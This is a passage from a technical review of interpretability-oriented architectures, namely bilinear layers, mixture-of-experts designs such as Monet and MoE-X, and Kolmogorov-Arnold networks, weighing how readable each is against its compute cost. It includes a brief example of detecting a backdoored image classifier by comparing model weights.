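They also sampled features more broadly from three models with 33 million to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained, and the fit was generally worse for inactive features. The fit also depended on how long the autoencoder was trained. Training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but raised a standard measure of the autoencoder's quality only from 0.60 to 0.66. With a less thoroughly trained autoencoder, the same layer would have seemed much less readable.

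Eigenvectors can also be polysemantic. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) studied what made a one-layer model predict "swim". The leading eigenvector responded to phrases like "love to", but also to text about putting on clothes, because "swim" can begin "swimsuit". This is partly because eigenvectors of one matrix must be perpendicular, while features in superposition overlap, so they cannot all be eigenvectors. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg expect that interpreting language models will require dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, as well as eigenvectors.

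### Depth, attention and normalisation

A second bilinear layer multiplies the quadratic expressions from the first layer together, so a stack of L layers can produce polynomials of degree 2^L, or 4,096 for 12 layers. Tracing eigenvectors backwards through the stack multiplies their number by the model's width at each layer. At a width of 300, each output has 90,000 eigenvectors after two layers and 27 million after three.

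Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoided this growth by analysing a stack of layers as a single object. They tested their algorithm on a three-layer classifier of photographed house numbers, and could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy. When they analysed each layer separately, 83 to 229 dimensions seemed to matter at each stage, but the joint analysis reduced this to between 2 and 13. Studying one layer at a time could therefore miss most of the structure. However, this was an easy case because the first two layers were almost linear, and the researchers expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

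Replacing the MLP layers also leaves two nonlinear parts of a transformer in place. One is normalisation, whose divisor depends on every entry of a token's vector. Dooms and colleagues used a version that divides by an average over many inputs, which they could fold into the weights after training. The other is softmax attention. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with the product of two attention patterns:

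scores = (Q₁x · K₁y)(Q₂x · K₂y)

Here x is the vector at the current position, y is the vector at an earlier one, and the Q and K matrices are two separate sets of the usual query and key weights. The layer multiplies these scores by a value computed from y, so the output is a polynomial of degree five.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of whole networks whose parts are all polynomial. Their measure uses only the weights and ignores irrelevant differences such as the order of the neurons. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. This backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images did not reveal it. Comparing outputs on clean images barely distinguished the versions from before and after the backdoor, with a separation of 0.09. The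 weight-based measure gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an auditor would already need to know the trigger.

The test had an earlier, clean version of the model for comparison, which an auditor may not have. The measure locates a change but doesn't explain it. The group's only language model for this work had two attention layers and no MLP layers. One senior author has since reported being unable to interpret a fully bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. There is also little independent confirmation. Dooms is an author of all four experimental papers on reading these models, and the 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* covers only three substantive works on interpretability.

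### The cost of bilinear layers

The first evidence was discouraging for bilinear layers. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) introduced gated linear units and compared them with bilinear layers in networks without attention. The bilinear network reached a perplexity of 61, and the gated network's was about 20 points lower, a gap of roughly 0.4 nats.

The gap nearly vanished in transformers. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained eight versions of a model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers to fill in missing stretches of web text. The gated versions had 2,048 neurons per layer instead of 3,072, which kept parameters and computation equal despite the third matrix. Five of the results were:

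| MLP layer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| GELU | 1.679 |
| ReLU | 1.677 |
| Gated, with sigmoid | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 |

The bilinear layer did better than the original gated linear unit, reversing the 2016 result. One possible reason is that softmax attention already gives a transformer some of the nonlinearity that the older networks had to get from their gates. If so, removing the softmax as well might reduce performance more than the table suggests.

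Whether bilinear layers reduce capability depends on the baseline. The bilinear model trails SwiGLU, the relevant baseline for a laboratory today, by 0.012 nats. By the simple conversion, it would need about 1.13 times as much compute to close that gap. It outperforms the ReLU model, which would need about 1.34 times as much compute to match it. These figures are rough, because the conversion comes from models that predict the next token and Shazeer trained each full-length model only once. In shorter runs, the gap between bilinear layers and SwiGLU was 0.016 nats, and the spread between repeated runs was 0.005 for bilinear layers and 0.010 for SwiGLU.

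Pearce and colleagues measured the difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers more directly, in six-layer models trained on TinyStories. With the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model's loss was 1.337 and the SwiGLU model's was 1.321. The SwiGLU model could reach 1.337 with 6% fewer passes, so the multiplier was about 1.06. The simple conversion would have given 1.22, which shows that an exponent fitted to one kind of text can mislead on another. With equal training time, the gap shrank to 1.337 against 1.336 because the bilinear model ran each step faster. The researchers note that better-optimised software could remove this speed advantage.

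A small loss of data efficiency matters more when data is scarce. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks improved with extra passes through the same images, while their bilinear networks sometimes did not. Their four-layer bilinear classifier was 86.5% accurate, against 88.0% for the ReLU version, so it made about an eighth more errors.

The senior author who could not interpret the GPT-2-sized model also ran the largest test of fully bilinear transformers. The test compared how much training four models of about 500 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 3.0 on web text. The models paired either SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with either softmax or bilinear attention. Changing the MLP layers made almost no difference. Bilinear attention needed slightly more training, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data. Its second set of query and key matrices also added about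 10% to its parameters. Counting those at six FLOPs per parameter per token raises the compute multiplier from 1.04 to about 1.14.

These figures assume that all four models run equally fast. In practice, softmax attention was much faster because it had specialised GPU code and bilinear attention did not. In principle, bilinear attention can need less computation on long texts, because without a softmax the multiplications can be reordered so that the work grows in proportion to the text's length n instead of n². With attention heads of the common size 128, this saves computation on texts longer than 128², or about 16,000, tokens. Past that length, however, the matrix of scores can no longer have full rank, so bilinear attention can express fewer patterns than softmax attention. Allowing for these uncertainties, the experimenter estimated that bilinear attention was between 15% worse and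 10% better than softmax attention.

The bilinear versions had done much worse in earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small. Tuning may explain this, because the training code came from a public project that had tuned its settings and architecture for softmax attention at almost exactly that size. The softmax baseline therefore had an advantage in the small runs that it probably lost in the larger ones, so the experimenter did not conclude that the bilinear versions' disadvantage shrinks as models grow. Separating the effect of size from the effect of tuning would require tuning each design at several sizes and fitting a scaling law. A loss of 3.0 is also an easy target, and a multiplier can grow as targets get harder, as it did for LSTMs.

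Theory is little help in predicting the trend. Shazeer attributed the success of gated layers only to "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood.

A laboratory could also convert an existing model instead of training a new one. The swish function has an adjustable form, z · sigmoid(βz). SwiGLU uses β = 1, and at β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, which leaves a bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, in this way. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million, all on a single GPU. The loss ended about 0.05 nats above that of an unconverted model with the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking.

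The simple conversion from loss turns a gap of 0.05 nats into a multiplier of about 1.4 at a loss near 2.3, which the unconverted model reached in the earlier TinyLlama experiment. This multiplier reflects an unfinished model conversion, so it doesn't measure the penalty for training a bilinear model from the start. Converting a model may also alter its knowledge and circuits unpredictably, as Pearce, Dooms and Rigg warn, so an explanation of the converted model may not hold for the original. But the extra training used only about 0.013% as many tokens as TinyLlama's original training. Repeating it on much larger open models would take relatively little compute and could show whether the gap grows with size, though it would leave softmax attention in place.

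## Mixture-of-experts layers

Mixture-of-experts layers gain capability for a given amount of compute, so their compute multiplier is below 1, whereas sparse and bilinear MLP layers at best lose very little capability. If the experts were readable, the interpretability tax would be negative. But developers adopted these layers for efficiency, and researchers disagree about how readable the experts are. Two research designs, Monet and MoE-X, are meant to make them more readable.

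### How routing works

The router, which picks a few experts for each token, has one vector per expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its vector with the token's vector.

Suppose the token's vector is (1, 2) and four experts have router vectors (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1). Their scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the layer uses two experts per token, it keeps the first two and never runs the others. A softmax turns the surviving scores into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first expert outputs (1, 0) and the second outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 · (1, 0) + 0.27 · (0, 2), or about (0.73, 0.54). In general,

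y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the k chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is an expert's output and gᵢ(x) is its weight.

The computation per token depends on k and the size of each expert, but hardly at all on the number of experts. Developers can therefore add experts, which gives the model more parameters for storing knowledge, with almost no increase in computation per token.

### Adoption and savings

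Mixtures of experts now dominate among leading models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the ten highest-ranked models with disclosed architectures on Artificial Analysis, an independent testing site, all used them. The developers of several open-weight models give these parameter counts:

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
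|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | 9% |

Estimates of the compute saving vary widely. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues estimated that a well-configured mixture trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the ratio exceeds 40 at 10^25 FLOPs. These ratios correspond to compute multipliers of 0.05 and less than 0.025, though the second is a long extrapolation.

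*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that suggests a smaller saving. OLMoE, an open model with 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, averaged 50.2% on eight benchmarks after training on 100 billion tokens. Dense models with 1.3 billion and 3.8 billion parameters averaged 48.4% and 52.0% after training on the same number of tokens. By interpolation, OLMoE performed like a dense model with about 2.2 billion parameters, which implies a multiplier near 0.6. The comparison may understate the saving, because the models had different training data and the OLMoE result probably comes from early in its 5-trillion-token run.

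The saving also applies only to compute. Inactive experts still have to be stored in memory, and a dense model with the same total number of parameters would usually perform better.

### Superposition inside experts

In their survey, Gao and colleagues classify mixtures of experts as "explicit modularization", because the router's choices show which modules processed each token. Knowing this helps a person only if the modules themselves are understandable.

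Elhage and colleagues' argument about computing only active neurons implies that skipping unused experts should reduce superposition. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, 2025) tested toy models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, either in one dense network or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. With more experts, this number fell towards one, and features in different experts could no longer interfere with each other.

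The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This comparison held total parameters equal, which is the least favourable condition for a mixture. The paper describes a construction that would eliminate superposition by giving every combination of active features its own expert. With 100 features and three active at a time, it would need 161,700 experts.

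Less superposition does not guarantee readable neurons, because features can be perpendicular to each other without lining up with individual neurons, which leaves each neuron polysemantic. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 real language models by training simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX code, from only a few neurons. One neuron was often enough to detect a concept in a mixture-of-experts model but seldom in a dense model. OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family with seven times as many active parameters. Models that used a smaller share of their experts also did better, and Herbst et al. suggest that this trend could eventually eliminate the interpretability tax.

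The test favoured mixtures of experts in two ways. It searched every expert in every layer for the best neuron, which gave the mixtures many more candidates. It also tested each expert's neurons only on tokens the router had sent to that expert, so a neuron could look specific to one concept because the router had already filtered out the others.

### What ordinary experts specialise in

Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise in topics, syntax or particular tokens. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts perform narrow tasks. They gave a language model the 20 texts on which an expert's output was largest and asked it to describe the expert's role. The descriptions included closing brackets in LaTeX and the administrative geography of Iran. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether the expert was active on a given text, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy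 with a maximum of 1) mostly above 0.8.

To test causation, researchers wrote new prompts from the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. The expected expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the target word. On prompts written for other experts, it went unselected 80% of the time. This control provides little evidence, because OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per layer, and a randomly chosen expert would go unselected 87.5% of the time. The result on matching prompts is more informative.

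In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reached the less encouraging conclusion that experts have some coherence but most combine many unrelated specialities. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single topic would have all its features in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Explanations that listed several features scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on tokens.

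These results are compatible because Herbst and colleagues labeled each expert using the texts that produced its strongest outputs. A label can be accurate for those texts but miss much of what the expert does on others. The ratings of SoLU neurons had the same weakness.

Neuron-level evidence helps explain why the topic and token accounts both found support. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the most important 6.25% of expert neurons for subjects such as medicine and code. Two text samples from the same subject shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15–24%. Between 13% and 23% of experts held an unusually large share of a subject's neurons, and the router preferred them for that subject, but it also used them for other subjects. Neurons therefore specialise by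 topic, but this specialisation does not follow the boundaries between experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every subject.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that the router's scores are linear in the token's vector, so tokens with similar vectors must receive similar scores. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code. In later layers, where the vector contains more context, the experts chosen for the two kinds of text diverged. Wang et al. conclude that understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding the vectors themselves, a problem that remains unsolved for dense models.

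Ye and colleagues propose interpreting the sequence of experts that process a token instead of any single expert. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that followed the same path through nine middle layers often shared a meaning across languages. For example, "overseas" and two Chinese words for it followed the same path. But nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, even counting only the top expert in each layer, which is too many for a person to inspect.

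### Monet

Park and colleagues designed Monet with 262,144 experts in every layer to try to make each expert narrow enough to have a single meaning. Storing that many experts separately would be impractical. They calculate that PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts, would need about 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts.

Monet builds its experts from interchangeable halves. In the simpler version, each layer stores 512 first halves, which turn the input into neuron activations, and 512 second halves, which turn activations into an output. Any first half can join any second half:

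Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to first half i, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to second half j, and σ is the activation function. The 1,024 stored halves, 512 of each kind, combine into 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. The router scores the two sets separately and multiplies the results, so the weight of expert (i, j) is gᵢgⱼ. A second version, vertical decomposition, splits each expert's neurons and outputs into left and right parts. It performed better than the first.

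The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each and compared them with dense models of similar total size. The average scores on eight benchmarks for the vertical version were:

| Monet | Dense baseline | Without examples: Monet / dense | With five examples: Monet / dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 770 million | 45.3% / 46.3% | 48.5% / 49.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 47.8% / 48.4% | 51.0% / 51.8% |
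| 4.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 51.1% / 52.0% | 55.0% / 56.7% |

The middle Monet model performed like a dense model of about 1.1 billion parameters, and the largest like one of 2.6 to 2.9 billion, based on interpolation between the dense models' scores. If compute is proportional to parameters, Monet needed about 1.25 times the compute of an equally good dense model at the middle size and 1.4 to 1.6 times at the largest. Benchmark averages are noisy, so these results are only weak evidence that the multiplier grows with model size.

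Monet also gives up the usual savings in computation from using experts, because it processes all the stored halves and gives the unselected ones a weight of zero. It does this to run efficiently on current hardware. OLMoE, with about a third as many active parameters, scored nearly as well as the largest Monet model.

In return, Monet makes it possible to remove knowledge of a subject. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router selected it at least twice as often for that subject as for any other, then deleted all of that subject's experts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy in the targeted subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points, with an average of about 2.7, while accuracy in other subjects usually changed by a point or less. A model of this size answers only about 35% of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%, so the average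 deletion removed roughly a quarter of the measurable knowledge. No OLMoE expert met the criterion for specialising in a subject.

Deleting experts worked better in a version trained on code. Removing the Python experts cut the success rate by 30.6 points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on five other languages. In another test, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text reduced the probability of a toxic continuation after a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, without changing average benchmark scores.

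### MoE-X

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed MoE-X to make the neurons in a mixture of experts more readable. Their earlier tests on small models had found that width and sparsity both helped. A mixture of experts is mathematically one very wide MLP in which most neurons are switched off in blocks, but nearly all the neurons within an ordinary expert are active. MoE-X therefore uses ReLU inside each expert. In a chess model, this reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

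MoE-X also replaces the router with a rule that favours experts likely to activate few neurons. Counting them exactly would mean running every expert, so the rule treats the weights of an expert's D neurons as draws from a normal distribution. The inputs to the neurons then have a mean μ and standard deviation σ that the layer can calculate cheaply, and the expected number of active neurons is

D · Φ(μ/σ)

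where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 1,000 neurons, μ/σ = −1 predicts 159 active neurons and μ/σ = 0 predicts 500, so the router would prefer the first.

Chess provides a known answer against which to test readability, because the model's neurons can be compared with the actual board. The coverage score takes the best single neuron for each fact about the board and averages their F1 scores. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the board. All the models below had the same number of active parameters:

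| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |

An ordinary mixture of experts achieved almost all of the gain in coverage. Adding ReLU without the new router raised the reconstruction score to 0.829, which was most of the further gain. MoE-X started from the weights of a trained dense model, so its total training compute includes the compute used to train that model.

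On ordinary text, MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4 at the smaller of two sizes and 14.8 at the larger, compared with 22.8 and 17.2 for dense models. It used 45–57% more active parameters, so these results do not show an advantage at equal compute. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model is the better baseline for a laboratory that already uses experts. Its perplexity was 18.4 at the smaller size and 15.4 at the larger, so MoE-X was about 0.06 nats worse at the smaller size and 0.04 nats better at the larger. Results on three other text collections were also mixed, so any loss of capability is too small to detect in these comparisons. In automated tests of neuron explanations, the smaller MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model, and the larger one surpassed it.

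### Load balancing

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the rest undertrained. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because experts often sit on different chips and the busiest one delays the others. Developers therefore usually add a penalty to the training loss. A common form is

αN Σ fₑPₑ

where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the share of tokens sent to expert e, Pₑ is its average router probability and α sets the strength. With four experts and one chosen per token, the expression is α when use is perfectly even and 4α when one expert gets everything.

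Some human concepts are much rarer than others. An expert dedicated to US states should be inactive on nearly all text, but a perfectly balanced layer that uses 8 of 64 experts sends each one 12.5% of tokens, so each expert has to combine many concepts. Lasy and colleagues point out that if each training batch covers only a few topics, balancing also forces the router to spread one topic over many experts.

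Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a related result for a simplified version of the penalty. To minimise it, the router has to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which may be their topic. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in models that balance their experts without a penalty. Balancing over larger and more varied batches should also reduce this effect.

Changing the balancing method may not stop routers from combining unrelated concepts in one expert. Lasy and colleagues argue that combining them also reduces interference. Chemistry and poetry rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both, whereas two branches of chemistry would often compete for the same neurons.

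### More and smaller experts

Krajewski and colleagues measured what happens when developers divide experts into smaller ones and activate proportionally more of them. Their scaling law is

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, G is how many times smaller each expert is than a standard MLP layer, and the other letters are fitted constants. Loss falls as G rises, but with diminishing returns, and the router's own computation grows. The best value of G increases with the training budget, and experts as large as a standard MLP were almost never the best choice.

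Smaller experts allow more precise combinations. Choosing 2 of 16 experts gives 120 possibilities, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 gives about 4.4 billion, with the same number of parameters and nearly the same compute. But if the load is balanced, each expert receives 12.5% of tokens in both cases. For experts to fire rarely, the layer must also activate a smaller share of them. Kimi K2 activates 8 of 384, so an average expert fires on about 2% of tokens, which is still far more often than most individual concepts appear.

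Efficiency and readability therefore both improve with more experts and sparser routing, at least up to a point. PEER and Monet, which had by far the most experts in the chess test, were both less readable than the dense model, which suggests that experts can be too small. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the paired scoring that makes so many experts practical, because experts that share half of their score cannot specialise independently. If so, a different router might solve the problem, but none of these studies varied expert size in a language model while measuring both loss and readability.

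## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

All the designs covered so far keep ordinary weights, so each connection multiplies its input by a single number. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) instead learns a curve for each connection, which a person can plot. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the design as a more accurate and more readable alternative to the MLP. KANs have worked well on small scientific problems, but in language models they have done worse than a good MLP. The versions that run at an acceptable speed also no longer have a separate curve for each connection.

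### Curves on the connections

An MLP adds up weighted inputs before applying a fixed nonlinear function, and a KAN layer reverses the order. Every connection applies its own function to one input, and each node only adds up the results:

yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is input i, yⱼ is the value of node j, and φⱼᵢ is the function on the connection between them. Each function has the form

φ(x) = w₁ · swish(x) + w₂ · spline(x)

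where w₁ and w₂ are trainable weights. A spline is a smooth curve that joins short polynomial pieces, usually cubics, end to end. Training adjusts its shape, and dividing its range into more intervals (a finer grid) lets it follow more detail.

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with two inputs, five middle nodes and one output to multiply two numbers. Pruning left two middle nodes and six curves, all of them straight lines or parabolas. The network had found the identity

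xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²)

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network can multiply x and y using two hidden nodes. The first node adds two straight lines to get x + y, and the second adds two parabolas to get x² + y². The output is half the square of the first node minus half of the second. For x = 3 and y = 4, the nodes equal 7 and 25, and the output is 24.5 − 12.5 = 12. Anyone who plots the six curves can work out the formula, but no single curve shows the multiplication. A bilinear layer performs it in one step.

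### What the theorem guarantees

The name comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. By this theorem, addition and functions of one variable are enough to write any continuous function of n variables on a bounded region:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p))

The inner sum runs over the n inputs and the outer sum over 2n + 1 terms. The formula is a two-layer KAN with 2n + 1 middle nodes, or five for a function of two variables.

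The theorem guarantees only that such functions exist. They may be jagged or even fractal, and training may never find them if they are, so researchers had long regarded the theorem as useless for machine learning. Liu and colleagues responded by adding layers. For example, exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) has a smooth three-layer form but possibly no smooth two-layer one. The original theorem does not cover deeper networks, so the design relies on the hope that most useful functions are smooth and combine simpler parts.

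The researchers also proved that if a function has a smooth KAN representation, the error of a KAN with cubic splines can fall as G⁻⁴, where G is the number of intervals in each spline. Using ten times as many intervals then cuts the error bound by a factor of 10,000, regardless of the number of inputs. They left open whether tasks such as language modelling have smooth representations and whether training would find them.

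### Results on scientific problems

For a network of fixed shape, the parameter count N is proportional to G, so the theory predicts that error falls as N⁻⁴. An older theory predicts N^(−4/d) for a function of d variables, which is much slower when d is large. On five test formulas, KANs came close to the faster rate, while MLPs improved slowly and then levelled off. But the researchers chose formulas they knew had smooth representations. The exponent also describes error on noise-free formulas, so it cannot be compared with exponents for text, where loss has a floor. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) reports that in image classification, the exponent for three newer kinds of KAN changes as the dataset grows.

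Other results were mixed. On a standard physics equation, a KAN with about 100 parameters had one-hundredth the error of an MLP with about 10,000. The solution was a simple formula, which may have favoured the KAN. On equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks, KANs and MLPs performed about equally. KANs took about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters.

In the best-known demonstration of KANs, the task was to predict one property of a knot from 17 others. Google DeepMind had done this with 78.0% accuracy using an MLP with about 300,000 parameters. A KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6%, and plots of its 31 curves showed which inputs mattered. Another group soon reached 80% using an MLP with 60 parameters, so the task did not require a large network.

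Liu and colleagues then tried to recover a formula. Mathematicians had already found a short one with 83.1% accuracy. The KAN's formula was slightly more accurate, at 84.0%, but it was a long expression of nested sines, tangents and exponentials. The method produced something close to the mathematicians' version only after the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials. Even a tiny KAN may therefore need an expert's guess before people can turn its curves into an explanation.

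### Comparisons at equal parameters and equal compute

Comparisons at equal parameter counts favor KANs because KANs use more compute per parameter. A connection in an MLP has one parameter and takes two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition. A KAN connection with a cubic spline on three intervals has 9 parameters and takes 204 FLOPs, according to the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024). A KAN therefore uses about 11 times as much compute as an MLP with the same number of parameters.

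Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs at equal parameter counts and at equal compute. On eight symbolic formulas, KANs did better on seven at equal parameter counts, but at equal compute they did better on two, worse on one and about equally well on the other five. MLPs did better on all eight image datasets, six of eight general machine learning datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text classification tasks. The other text task had no clear winner.

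The researchers then gave MLPs spline activation functions, and these MLPs matched or beat KANs on every symbolic formula. This suggests that KANs' advantage came from the splines, not from putting them on the connections. Giving each connection its own curve, which is supposed to make a KAN readable, may therefore add little accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also contradicted a claim that KANs avoid forgetting old tasks. After learning handwritten digits in three batches, KANs scored 0% on the first two, while MLPs kept at least 50% accuracy. All the networks were small, with at most a few hidden layers, and none generated text.

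### The Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer

Splines require extra arithmetic, and they are also slow because the usual way to evaluate them is recursive, which suits GPUs badly. GPUs also cannot apply one function to many numbers at once if every connection has its own function. When *Kolmogorov–Arnold Transformer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) put ordinary KAN layers into an image transformer, the model performed poorly on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification.

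Their repaired design, KAT, made three changes. It replaced splines with ratios of polynomials, which take 21 FLOPs to evaluate according to *KanAdapter* (2026). It made groups of inputs share one function. It also set the starting weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. Each layer then computes

y = W F(x)

where F applies the shared functions to the inputs and W is an ordinary weight matrix. If 768 inputs form eight groups, the layer has eight curves, and each of its connections uses a scaled copy of one of them. This is close to an MLP with an adjustable activation function. A person can plot the eight curves but still has to make sense of a dense weight matrix, so the changes that made KANs practical also removed most of what made them readable.

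KAT's largest version, with 87 million parameters, classified 82.3% of ImageNet images correctly, about three points more than an ordinary transformer of the same size. Much of that gap came from the training recipe, because an ordinary transformer trained with KAT's recipe reached 81.8%. Compared with transformers trained this way, KAT's advantage shrank as the models grew, from 2.4 points at 6 million parameters to 1.4 at 22 million and 0.5 at 87 million.

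The design needs only slightly more FLOPs than an MLP, but *FlashKAT* (Raffel and Chen, 2025) found that it trained 102 to 123 times more slowly. GPU threads spent most of their time waiting to update the shared coefficients. Rewritten code ran up to 86.5 times faster, though KAT still processed 27–30% fewer images per second than an ordinary transformer. Most of the slowdown therefore came from the original code rather than the design.

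### Language models

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Fourier Networks* (2025) reports an early test in a language model, in which a KAN variant improved on the MLP in GPT-2 small. The baseline was weak, however. The MLP version had a perplexity of 184.5 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained an MLP model of similar size to a perplexity of 16.6 on WikiText-103.

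Alves and Vicente ran the most careful comparison on BabyLM, a collection of about 10 million words that includes speech to children. They trained each of their main 14-million-parameter models with ten random seeds. KAT's shared functions gave a loss of 3.800 nats, better than a plain GELU MLP at 3.820 but worse than SwiGLU at 3.770. All three scored about 63% on a grammar test.

The original kind of KAN, with a spline on every connection, did much worse. Its loss was roughly 0.25 nats higher than theirs, and it scored about 59% on the grammar test. By the simple conversion, that loss gap is a multiplier of nearly 3. The spline model probably had fewer parameters, which may explain part of the gap.

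The researchers also trained two larger kinds of model. The multipliers below are rough and again use the simple conversion:

| Parameters | Functions in the KAN-type model | KAN-type result | MLP result | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Shared ratios of polynomials | 3.800 nats | 3.770 nats | 1.14 |
| 125 million | Tiny neural networks on connections | Perplexity 20.96 | Perplexity 16.58 | 3.8 |
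| 286 million | Shared ratios of polynomials | 0.890 bits per byte | 0.846 bits per byte | 2.3 |

The model with 286 million parameters appears to be the largest KAN-type language model with a published MLP baseline. Its loss was measured in bits per byte, which is like nats per token but is calculated per byte of text and with base-2 logarithms. After twice as many training steps, the model reached 0.862 bits per byte, still worse than the MLP after half that number of steps. This agrees with a multiplier above 2, although the researchers restarted the learning-rate schedule partway through. The model processed 290,000 tokens per second during training, against 508,000 for the MLP, so matching the MLP's loss would take about four times as long on the same hardware.

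The multiplier for shared functions is higher at 286 million parameters than at 14 million. This is weak evidence that the multiplier rises with model size, because the two comparisons used different text and tokenizers, and the comparison at 286 million used single short runs. It is consistent with the survey by Gao and colleagues, which cites work showing that KANs fall further behind MLPs as models or their inputs grow.

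### Reading a million curves

The knot network had 31 curves, and each input was a known mathematical quantity. A small transformer has far more curves, and its inputs are not labeled quantities. In a six-layer KAN with about 10 million parameters, Alves and Vicente reconstructed all 884,736 curves. Only 0.4% were inactive, and 88% were clearly nonlinear. A person who spent ten seconds on each curve would need about 2,500 hours to view them all. The number of curves grows with the square of the width, so a similar model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 would have more than 500 million.

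Pruning removes too few curves to change this. Deleting the least active 20–25% raised the loss by less than 0.005 nats but left at least 660,000 curves. Ordinary MLPs tolerated nearly as much pruning of their least active neurons.

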